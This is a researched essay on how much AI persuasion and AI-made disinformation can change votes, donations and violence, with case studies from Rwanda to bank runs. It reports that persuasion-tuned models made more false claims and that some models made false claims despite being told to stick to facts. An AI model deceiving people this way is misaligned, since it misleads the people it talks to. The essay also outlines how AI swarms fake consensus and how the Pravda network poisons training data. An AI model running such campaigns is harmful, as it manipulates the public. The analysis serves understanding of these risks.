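The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. So in the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI limited to human length and speed. With those limits, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

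The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. Consistent with this, participants' ratings of the slower AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the fall in how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood.

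The AI seems to persuade by making more points than a person has time to type, and more than the listener has time to check. It doesn't seem to need unusual charm or to exploit each listener's hidden weaknesses. Human persuaders did no better by telling stories or asking sympathetic questions than by giving facts.

This explanation is incomplete because the constraint changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The statistical relationship also rests on only thirteen averages. The data don't show why extra claims help. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiment may also have exaggerated the humans' disadvantage, because nobody could paste in text and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a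 reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster.

Limiting AI's speed would reduce its persuasive power less than the tie suggests. The slow version was still as persuasive as coached champion debaters, who are very rare, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once.

### Getting people to give money

People can change a survey answer without giving up any money, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more.

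The result matters because earlier research had found that an AI's success in changing attitudes does not necessarily predict its success in changing behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave Claude different instructions this time, telling it to explain what a donation would achieve. But a pound that someone has just received from a researcher is easy to give away. The canvassers were also typing, whereas much of a street fundraiser's skill may lie in voice and manner.

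All four experiments are also limited because the persuaders were strangers to the participants, who had volunteered for paid surveys. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the AI wins over a committee by giving it good advice for months. A single chat about British policy provides little evidence about whether a model could do that. Persuading officials might be harder, because they have advisers and rivals who will contradict the AI, or easier, because they would have come to rely on it.

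### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the team contacted its participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, a test with a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

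The remaining effect of 1.9 percentage points is small, but it is some evidence that people weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. It also suggests that the effect of rapidly delivered facts doesn't fade faster than that of a human's slower arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister this follow-up, so it deserves a little less weight than the main results.

A persuader can use nearly the whole effect if a harmful decision follows within days of the conversation. But because the effect decays, harm that depends on opinions staying changed for years requires persuading the same people repeatedly. Millions of people talk to chatbots every week, but none of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

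### Elections, training and accuracy in the 2025 experiments

AI seems to change people's views of presidential candidates less than their views of policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. (This Lin is not the security researcher who testified to Congress.) Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, report that the American sample included more than 2,300 people, each of whom exchanged three rounds of messages with the model. Support for the favoured candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later.

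In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. Most voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump. Participants in the candidate experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made some of them wary.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants to find out what makes a model persuasive. Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Training a finished model specifically to persuade made a larger difference, raising its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Vargiu and Nai report that a version combining every technique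 shifted opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

If training matters more than size, the most persuasive system may not be the newest or largest. A campaign or government could train a smaller model to persuade people, and rules that apply only to the largest models would not cover it.

Personalisation seems to matter less than many people fear. In the 2025 experiments, it increased persuasion less than training or instructions did. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that neither tailoring a message to its reader nor letting the reader discuss it was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. These results give little support to the idea that an AI could read your data and find exactly the words to control you, though finer personal data than these researchers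 used could still help.

More worryingly, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A likely reason is that when a model is pushed to make more factual claims, the added claims are less accurate. In the candidate experiments most claims were accurate, but models supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more false ones, even though they were instructed to stick to facts.

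In the 2026 experiments, whether people felt that a persuader had lied to them had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. Persuasion doesn't require lying, since some of the persuasive models were more accurate than the humans. But because the audience mostly won't notice false claims, accuracy depends on whoever trains and instructs the model.

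The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a model that argued against it. Their confidence in the belief fell by about the same amount whether the researchers told them they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. This suggests that labelling a persuader as an AI won't make it much less persuasive.

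### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent about $50,000 on AI-generated advertisements in 2024 and more than $187 million before the congressional and state elections of 3 November 2026. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* attributes both figures to the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. The group counted close to 300 of these advertisements. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

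Many of the advertisements looked fake, and their makers didn't seem to mind. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, inside a Trojan horse with three other left-wing politicians in Greek armour. Another showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, the campaign of the Republican Ken Paxton released a video advertisement that showed his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon.

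El-Sayed and Talarico both won. So did Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, after an opponent's advertisement showed her promoting a "political delusion pill". Strategists from both parties told the reporters that the advertisements hadn't been especially memorable or decisive. A voter in Dallas remembered thinking how fake the ones he'd seen were, but he couldn't recall what they were about.

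These advertisements are a poor test of the experimental findings, because a thirty-second video can't answer questions or produce 37 claims. Voters who converse with an AI about politics are a closer comparison, but there were few of them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Most political questions people ask chatbots are also factual, such as when the election takes place, so the person isn't inviting an argument. Some campaigns now reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters, which is much closer to the experiments, and its effects would be more interesting to measure.

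### Why election results can't measure the effect

Suppose a candidate loses by six points after showing AI advertisements. She might have lost by eight without them, or by five. We can't tell from the result alone whether the advertisements helped or hurt her, because we can't observe the same election without them.

Paxton's two races show why election results are poor evidence of whether AI advertising works. During the Republican primary, an AI advertisement supporting him showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. In the general election, his campaign attacked Talarico with deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries of real people), and Paxton lost. Other factors probably decided both contests.

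The advertisers were also unrepresentative. Republicans bought most of the advertisements in a year when many polls predicted a Democratic landslide, so candidates who used AI were likely to lose more often whether or not it helped them. A fair test would randomly choose which areas or voters saw an AI advertisement, then compare them with the rest.

The likely effects are small enough to disappear in a landslide. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising in general shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Conversations may do more, but only among those who have them:

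change in vote share = share of voters reached × share of those who switch

As a hypothetical example, if a campaign gets 5% of voters to talk to its chatbot and 3% of those switch to its side, its vote share rises by 0.15 points. In a state with four million voters, the campaign gains 6,000 votes and its opponent loses 6,000. That shift would decide an extremely close race but would be too small to notice in most others.

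The midterms give weak evidence against the most alarming predictions. If AI advertisements could move voters by ten points, $187 million in spending would probably have produced some surprising Republican victories, and few observers reported any. But the results are equally consistent with no effect and with a one-point effect in either direction.

### Covert foreign campaigns

American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others tried to influence the midterms, though their efforts appeared minimal overall. There was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered counts. According to CNA, the campaigns that researchers uncovered mostly had trouble finding an audience. Graphika, a social network analysis company, studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of the attention they received came from within their own circles.

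The campaigns published plenty of material. In early October, a long-running Russian operation known as Doppelgänger targeted American, Israeli and French politics at the same time, using more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts on X, with more than 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. OpenAI reported an Iran-linked campaign that had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025, most of them about relations between the United States and Iran rather than the midterms.

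This evidence covers only the operations that investigators caught. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that others may have gone unnoticed, or come to light only much later. A campaign run through private messages would be particularly hard to detect. Even so, the known cases suggest that reaching a large audience is harder than producing many posts.

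### What 112 British falsehoods could do

False information can affect more than votes. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 falsehoods that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had investigated between January 2025 and March 2026. AI had made or altered the content, or seemed to have. The researchers asked whether each item was substantially false, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people could and might act on it harmfully.

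They found a real potential for specific harm in 46 of the 112, spread over eight fields.

| Field of possible harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Social unrest or vigilante violence | A picture of a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital |
| Abuse serious enough to damage someone's health | A picture of a man injured in the Bondi Beach shooting having fake blood applied |
| Financial loss | A story that a well-known money expert faced arrest for promoting a cryptocurrency platform |
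| Damage to health | A forged video of a health expert selling menopause supplements |
| Less trust in the police and courts | Police officers kneeling before a group of Muslims |
| Opposition to climate policy | A government limit of two flights a year |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | A plan to scan every phone in the country |
| Changed political and social attitudes | The prime minister announcing new fines and charges |

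The other 66 had little or no such potential. Seventeen were only narrowly inaccurate, such as a fake picture of Venezuela's president in American custody, where he really was at the time. Nineteen concerned things that hardly mattered, such as a sports car that supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires. In 24 cases, too few people believed the claim. For example, about 1.8 million people watched a fake video of a cruise ship dumping sewage into the sea, but the comments came overwhelmingly from viewers who could tell it was fake. In the last six cases, the believers had no way to do harm, for example because they lived nowhere near the hurricane in the video.

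A large audience did not mean an item was dangerous. Over half of the 22 items with at least a million views had little or no potential for specific harm. An item with a small audience can still have influence if the right people see it. A fake video of a Conservative politician defecting to another party drew only about 2,000 views, but the story came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament.

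We can't tell from the collection how common any of this is. Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking and tends to publish the clear-cut cases, so the 46 out of 112 is not a rate for AI-generated content in general. Full Fact's verdict on AI was unequivocal in only 33 cases and close to certain in 13 more. We also can't tell how much difference the AI made, because the collection has no matching set of ordinary falsehoods. Most importantly, Cunliffe-Jones and his colleagues judged what could happen, partly from what similar claims had done before. In the Bondi Beach case, they found no evidence that the forgery had damaged the man's health.

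Two of the eight fields, violence and health, lead most directly to deaths, and nothing in the collection comes close to a million deaths. Riots and bank runs after false claims need separate evidence, as does the loss of trust over years. In the collection, "disinformation" covers everything from a harmless picture of a car to a possible trigger for violence, so the number of fake images is a very poor measure of risk.

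### Is attention the real limit?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that attention and demand, rather than supply, limit misinformation. The internet already holds more false stories than anyone could read. People who want them can easily find them, and people who don't mostly ignore them. Even if AI makes the stories a hundred times cheaper to produce, readers won't have more time to read them, so the extra stories will mostly compete with one another.

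Much of the evidence fits this view. The China-linked accounts produced content that few people read, and few of the cruise ship's viewers believed it. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose results give the strongest reason to worry, point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. They also concede that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

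Scholars have disagreed for a century about how much the media change minds. According to Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, researchers after the First World War believed the press, radio and film had great power over opinion, but studies from the 1940s found only limited effects. Since the 1970s, many have concluded that the media have strong effects on some audiences in some circumstances. The debate about online misinformation since 2016 has followed nearly the same course.

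The demand argument is strongest against fears of a flood of fake articles and weaker where people have already chosen to listen. Someone who asks a chatbot about a vaccine or a candidate is already giving it their attention, so whoever controls the chatbot doesn't have to compete for it. This audience was still small in 2026, when 8% of American adults used chatbots for election information, but it could grow even if nobody produced more fake articles.

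### Swarms and faked agreement

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe another way around the limit. They define a *swarm* as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories and work towards a shared goal, while each writes in its own way. The accounts adapt to people's reactions, need very little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms at once.

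An attack might begin with software that maps who talks to whom and picks a community worth influencing. The operator's accounts join that community and post for weeks about its members' interests, in the right slang and at irregular hours. Later, some of the accounts raise the same idea in different words, while others like those posts or pretend to be reluctantly persuaded. The operator sees which versions work and spreads them. Other accounts do the same in communities that normally disagree with this one, until the idea seems to have support on all sides.

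This kind of campaign creates apparent agreement, and people normally have good reason to treat agreement as evidence. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If one operator writes all 101 opinions, they are no better evidence than a single opinion, but a reader who thinks they come from separate people will be far too confident in them.

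This partly answers the demand argument. A swarm doesn't need people to look for false stories, because its accounts join groups where people already spend time. A familiar member of a hobby forum already has some of the group's attention, while an article has to attract readers. The group still has to accept the accounts, though, and the China-linked accounts in 2026 failed at roughly this point.

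Researchers found that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and just 1% of users saw 70% of its content. The two sides explain this differently. Schroeder and his colleagues partly blame the limits of human staff, who cost money, work slowly and can try only so many approaches. If staff were the bottleneck, AI removes it. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument implies that the audience was the problem. The concentration of readers looks more like an audience problem, since more posts of the same sort would mostly have reached the same people. But we can't tell from the 2016 campaign whether better posts in better-chosen places would have reached others.

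Some operations may target language models rather than human readers. A pro-Kremlin network known as Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that it mainly targets the software that collects text for training language models. If a model is trained on the false stories, it can later repeat them in answers to people's questions.

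There is little evidence that a complete AI swarm attack would work. Experiments show that models can persuade people, deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the Pravda network suggests that somebody is trying to influence training data. These are parts of a swarm attack, but none of them shows a swarm changing what a real community believes. Schroeder and his colleagues call their routes to harm "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms rank posts and how well they police fake accounts. They also expect some people to move to smaller groups or rely more on verified news, which would weaken the effect.

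The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because investigators have usually detected fake accounts by how similarly they behave, and a good swarm would avoid that. But if successful swarms leave no trace, the threat is also hard to disprove. Social media companies hold records that could help settle the question, including which accounts act together and whether real users change their views after encountering them. Outside researchers can see only what the companies choose to share.

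## Can false information kill many people or break institutions within days?

The effects of persuasion fade over months, but a rioter or a frightened depositor can do harm after being persuaded for only a few hours. Radio propaganda probably drew tens of thousands of people into the Rwandan genocide, a false cure helped to kill hundreds of Iranians within weeks, and one fake tweet cut the value of American shares by about $136 billion for a few minutes. False information alone did not come close to causing a million deaths in any of these cases. Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, played little or no part in most of them.

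### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994, after someone shot down the Rwandan president's plane, extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. In about a hundred days, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed between 500,000 and a million people. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches, claimed they were plotting to seize power, and told Hutus to kill or be killed.

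It is hard to tell how much killing the station caused, because the places where people listened most might have been more violent anyway. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to get around this problem. A hill between a transmitter and a village can block the signal, so two otherwise similar villages may differ in whether they could receive RTLM. He calculated reception across the country in 90-metre squares and compared it with the number of people later prosecuted for genocide crimes in 1,065 villages:

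log(people prosecuted) = β × share of village with reception + controls

The controls include the village's altitude, its distance from the transmitter, and its commune (the administrative area above the village). The estimate of β is about 0.5. Because the left side of the equation is a logarithm, going from no reception to full reception multiplies the number of people prosecuted by about e^0.5, or 1.65. Few villages had full reception, and an increase in coverage of a typical size (one standard deviation) raised participation by 12–13%.

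As a check, Yanagizawa-Drott repeated the analysis with Radio Rwanda, the state station, which was much less extreme. Its reception had no detectable effect, so radio reception alone doesn't seem to have increased violence.

He also found that militia violence rose in villages without reception if their neighbours within 10 kilometres could hear the station. Adding the two effects, he attributed about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or 10% of the total. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for violence by other civilians. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, the station caused about 50,000 of them, but he calls that assumption speculative. The number could be higher, since militias probably did most of the killing and the station affected them most.

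### Was the radio really responsible?

The political scientist Scott Straus had already disputed the popular idea that radio drove the genocide in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. The killing was nationwide, but the station's signal probably didn't reach the whole country, and the violence didn't reliably start first where reception was likely to be good. Most of the killing took place in the first month, but only four of the 34 broadcasts he had transcripts for were known to come from that month, and the most violent language mainly came later.

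Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their most important reason. Most said an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face.

Four transcripts are too few to show what a station broadcast for a month. The survey is stronger evidence, but a man recruited by a militia leader wouldn't mention the radio even if it had persuaded the leader. Yanagizawa-Drott's results suggest that roughly this happened, since most of the effect on militias came through neighbouring villages.

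The two accounts are closer than they look. About 15% of the perpetrators said that radio had led them to take part, which is close to Yanagizawa-Drott's 10%. Straus argued that radio was not the main cause, and an estimate of 10% is consistent with that. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), he repeated his view that radio's effects were "marginal and conditional". He puts more weight on the civil war, a state that could mobilise people in every village, and a long history of dividing people by ethnicity.

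Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that Yanagizawa-Drott relied on radio reception and had no figures on who actually listened. Even estimates of radio ownership range from under 10% of the population to about a third of households. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also found that adding reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions for villages left out of the calculation.

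This objection weakens the estimate but doesn't refute it. If reception is a poor measure of listening, the true effect of listening would normally be larger than the estimate. And a factor that caused a tenth of the violence might improve a forecast only slightly. But the 10% figure is only a rough guide, because it depends on one method and one set of court records.

The broadcasts were effective partly because some of what they said was true. RTLM told people that the new government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking Tutsi property, and it didn't. RTLM also had little competition. On the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda reportedly played only classical music while RTLM gave the news. RTLM's effect was about half as large in places where primary education was one standard deviation higher, perhaps because more people there could read newspapers.

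The commander of the UN peacekeepers asked other countries to jam the station. American officials estimated the cost at about $4 million and decided against it, partly out of concern for free speech and Rwanda's sovereignty.

### Facebook and the army in Myanmar

In August 2017, militants from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, attacked 30 police posts and a military base. The army responded with mass killings, rapes and the burning of villages. Nebehay reported for Reuters that some 700,000 Rohingya fled the crackdown. UN investigators considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative.

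Facebook was by far the most important source of online information in Myanmar. *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (Irving, 2018) reports that the investigators called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hatred, and cited a post by the army's commander as part of their evidence of genocidal intent. The post described the "Bengali problem", meaning the Rohingya, as an unfinished job.

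A later UN inquiry, IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), studied 43 pages that Facebook had removed in 2018. It found thousands of hateful posts from the second half of 2017 and clear ties to the military. The army was doing by hand much of what an AI swarm would do. The Irrawaddy reported that many of the pages had looked unrelated but shared administrators and internet addresses, and often published the same material within minutes of each other.

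This proves that the military spread hatred during its attack, but not how many people died because of the posts. The chairman of the first UN investigation said in Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018) that social media had played a "determining role". Five months later, his team was more cautious, writing in its report that the extent to which posts had led to real violence still had to be "independently and thoroughly examined" (quoted by Silicon Republic).

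The soldiers had commanders, so they didn't need Facebook to receive orders. The posts may have done more to make other people accept the violence or join in. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because nothing separated people who saw the posts from people who didn't, as hills in Rwanda separated those who could hear the radio from those who couldn't.

Generative AI played no known part, but Facebook used machine learning to decide which posts to show people. Irving argues that this favoured posts appealing to anger, fear and tribalism. If she is right, an older and less conspicuous kind of AI helped to spread the army's message. Removing pages didn't end the problem. Human Rights Myanmar still found persistent hate speech on Facebook about a decade later.

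### The riots after the Southport murders

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old attacked a Taylor Swift-themed dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and killed three girls. Within hours, social media posts gave him a false, Muslim-sounding name and claimed he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. He was born in Cardiff. The next evening, after the police had said the name was wrong, a crowd attacked officers and threw bricks at the town's mosque. Riots spread to other towns and cities over the following week. In Rotherham, rioters tried to burn a hotel with asylum seekers inside. The rioters killed nobody, though the fire could easily have killed people.

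The false name probably influenced the first rioters' choice of target, but it can't explain everything that followed. A judge allowed the media to publish the attacker's real name on 1 August, and some of the worst violence came after that. England's police inspectorate later found no compelling evidence that any one group had planned and coordinated the riots. People who were already angry about immigration may have rioted without believing that this attacker was an immigrant.

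In July 2025, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, which investigated the riots. It blamed "algorithmically accelerated misinformation", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK online safety regime ineffective on misinformation, MPs say*. The algorithms here, as in Myanmar, are mostly software that selects posts. People also shared AI-generated anti-Muslim pictures during the riots, but making up the false name did not require AI.

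The committee warned that generative AI could make the next crisis more dangerous and that Britain's Online Safety Act did not adequately address it. MPs repeated their call for reform in 2026 and the government resisted, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). The warning is reasonable, but the 2024 riots are weak evidence for it because AI-generated material doesn't seem to have been decisive.

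### False cures and refused vaccines

In early 2020, a rumour spread in Iran that drinking alcohol could prevent or cure Covid. Alcohol is illegal there for most people, so people bought it from bootleggers, and some of it contained methanol, which can blind or kill. Iran's coroner's authority counted 728 deaths from alcohol poisoning between 20 February and 7 April, compared with 66 in the whole previous year, according to an Associated Press report from that April.

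The rumour probably caused most of the increase, but not every death. Some people were drinking for pleasure, as they had in other years, and a rush to make hand sanitiser may have left bootleggers short of safe alcohol. There is no sign that AI wrote the rumour, and it would have taken little skill to write. Alcohol does kill the virus on hands, which must have made the rumour more believable.

Refusing a vaccine can kill far more people, but much more slowly. Jia, Hanage and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States*, estimated that vaccination could have prevented at least 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated American adults between May 2021 and September 2022. People often treat figures like this as the death toll of misinformation, which is a mistake. Some of the unvaccinated had trouble getting an appointment, and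 others thought an earlier infection had protected them or had distrusted doctors for years. The number we want is:

deaths from misinformation = preventable deaths × share of them due to misinformation

Nobody has measured the second factor well. In 2021, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security used a range of 5–30% for the share of voluntary non-vaccination caused by false information. If the same range applied to the 232,000 deaths, false information would have caused roughly 12,000 to 70,000 of them. This is only an illustration, because the people influenced by false information may have been older or younger than others who declined vaccination, with a very different risk of dying.

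The Council of Canadian Academies took a more direct approach in *Fault Lines* (2023). It used a model to estimate that about 2,800 deaths would have been prevented over nine months of 2021 if Canadians who thought Covid was a hoax or greatly exaggerated had got vaccinated as soon as they could. But some of them may have decided against the vaccine first and found reasons afterwards, in which case removing the false belief wouldn't have changed their decision.

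True stories about vaccines may have done more damage than false ones. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) tested how posts affected people's willingness to get vaccinated, and combined the results with data on how many Americans saw the posts. They estimated that sceptical posts that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced willingness 46 times as much as flagged posts, which were more persuasive per view but seen by far fewer people. One of the most widely seen stories, from the Chicago Tribune, accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination. Many readers would have concluded that the vaccine killed him, which the story did not establish.

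Generative AI had almost no role in any of this, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Recommendation software again helped determine what people saw.

### Two fake explosions

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about $136 billion within minutes. It recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the story. People wrote the tweet, but trading programs that scan the news may have sold shares before anyone could check it.

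On 22 May 2023, a picture that appeared to show smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It was probably AI-generated, and one of the accounts that shared it posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 dipped about 0.3% and then recovered. The local fire department said there had been no explosion.

A sentence with no picture moved the market more than an AI-generated picture did, probably because the sentence came from a real news agency's account. Two cases can't prove it, but they suggest that an attacker gains more from stealing a trusted identity than from making a better forgery. AI could help an attacker do either. Both shocks were easy to reverse because anyone near the building could see that it was intact.

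### Can a rumour break a bank?

A bank is easier to break than a stock index, because a false rumour that a bank is failing can start a run that makes it fail. Banks lend out or invest most of the money people deposit. If enough depositors want their money back at once, even a sound bank may have to sell its assets at a loss, so depositors who fear a run have a reason to withdraw before the others do.

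Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 because of information that was mostly true. On 8 March, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. The next day, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. They had requested another $100 billion for 10 March, the day regulators closed the bank. About 94% of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies whose founders and investors were talking to each other.

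Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, found that banks discussed more on Twitter before the crisis lost more of their share value during it, even after allowing for their losses and uninsured deposits. More intense discussion also predicted further falls in share price hour by hour, especially for banks in poor condition. This supports the view that social media speeds up a run on a weak bank. It doesn't show that tweets could bring down a strong one, and investors may tweet more about banks they already have reason to fear.

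*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023. Large depositors drove the withdrawals, and the affected banks tended to have weak finances. But many banks with similar problems had no run, so something else must have coordinated the depositors. Social media could have contributed, as could a publicly visible fall in a bank's share price.

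False rumours have also led customers to pull money or valuables out of banks, without any need for AI. In June 2014, depositors withdrew roughly €400 million from Bulgaria's First Investment Bank within hours, after anonymous messages told them their money wasn't safe. They had reason to be nervous, because the authorities had taken over another large Bulgarian bank a week earlier. First Investment Bank survived with government support. In May 2019, WhatsApp messages claimed that Britain's Metro Bank was about to collapse, and some customers queued to empty their safe deposit boxes. Metro had admitted to a serious accounting error that January, but it survived too.

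### The 2025 study of AI-made bank rumours

In February 2025, the British research group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a test of whether AI could start a bank run. They used AI to write false claims that customers' money was unsafe, then showed them to 500 British bank customers. About a third said they were "extremely likely" to move their money as a result, and another 27% were "somewhat likely" to. The two organisations combined these answers with advertising prices and average bank balances, and estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million of deposits.

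The study measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Moving savings takes more effort than saying you would, because it means opening another account or waiting at a branch. Outside the survey, customers might scroll past the rumour or see the bank's denial first. Most would also learn that the government guaranteed their deposits, at the time up to £85,000 per person at each bank.

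The estimate of £1 million is especially doubtful. For example, if £10 buys 2,000 views, viewers would have to move an average of £500 each, counting those who didn't notice the advertisement. If rumours were this powerful, the one about Metro Bank should have led customers to withdraw all their deposits.

The study shows that AI can produce bank rumours that people find believable, but not how much AI adds, because a person could have written the same claims.

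### What made false claims deadly

In both cases of mass killing, an organised armed force was behind the message, hostility already existed, and there was no correction that people trusted. Each of the other cases lacked at least one of these conditions, as the table shows.

| Case | Organised force behind the message | Existing hostility or weakness | Correction | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
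| Rwanda, 1994 | Government, army and militias | Civil war and ethnic division | A state station that listeners distrusted; newspapers many couldn't read | None |
| Myanmar, 2017 | The army | Decades of discrimination | Weak; Facebook admitted acting too slowly | Software that ranked posts |
| Southport riots, 2024 | No single organiser found | Anger about immigration | Police statement within about a day | Ranking software, some generated pictures |
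| Methanol in Iran, 2020 | None | Fear of Covid, unsafe alcohol | Official warnings that didn't reach or convince everyone | None known |
| Covid vaccines in America | None | Political division, distrust of officials | Plentiful, but many people distrusted it | Ranking software |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | None | Markets that react within seconds | Within minutes | Possibly trading programs |
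| Pentagon picture, 2023 | None | The same | Within the hour | Probably made the picture |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | None | Real losses, uninsured deposits | None possible, since the losses were real | At most, ranking software |

False information can kill people without an armed force. Mobs in India killed about thirty people in 2017 and 2018 over false rumours of child kidnappers, many of which spread on WhatsApp, and the Iranians who drank methanol did so without being forced. But without an organisation that could send killers from village to village, each rumour led to far fewer deaths than in Rwanda or Myanmar. A handful of famous cases can't establish a general rule, especially since thousands of hateful rumours have presumably led to nothing and left no record.

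Existing hostility also matters in larger comparisons. Danning cites research finding that antisemitic Nazi radio propaganda increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had historically been strong, but reduced them where it had been weak. He acknowledges that war may make people easier to persuade, because disbelieving a warning about an enemy could get them killed.

AI can supply the false message in any language and in as many versions as someone wants. It can also help remove the safeguard in the third condition, a trusted correction. A forged voice of a mayor or police chief could contradict the real one, and hundreds of fake neighbours could claim to have seen the attack. If a crowd has already gathered, a correction that is delayed or doubted for only a few hours may come too late to prevent violence. AI can also help counter false information, since chatbots have reduced people's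 belief in conspiracy theories, but people have to choose to talk to one.

AI can inflame hostility more easily than it can create it. Before the 1994 genocide, Rwanda's schools had taught ethnic stereotypes for decades, and no single conversation with a chatbot can have the same effect. It is easier to find people who already hate each other and give them a reason to act today, and AI can help find them.

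A language model can't supply a militia, roadblocks, or a government that lets murderers go free. A fake broadcast could promise that nobody will be punished, but in England the police arrested more than a thousand rioters, and anyone watching the news could see that. A rumour also can't create real losses at a bank, though it can draw attention to losses the bank already has.

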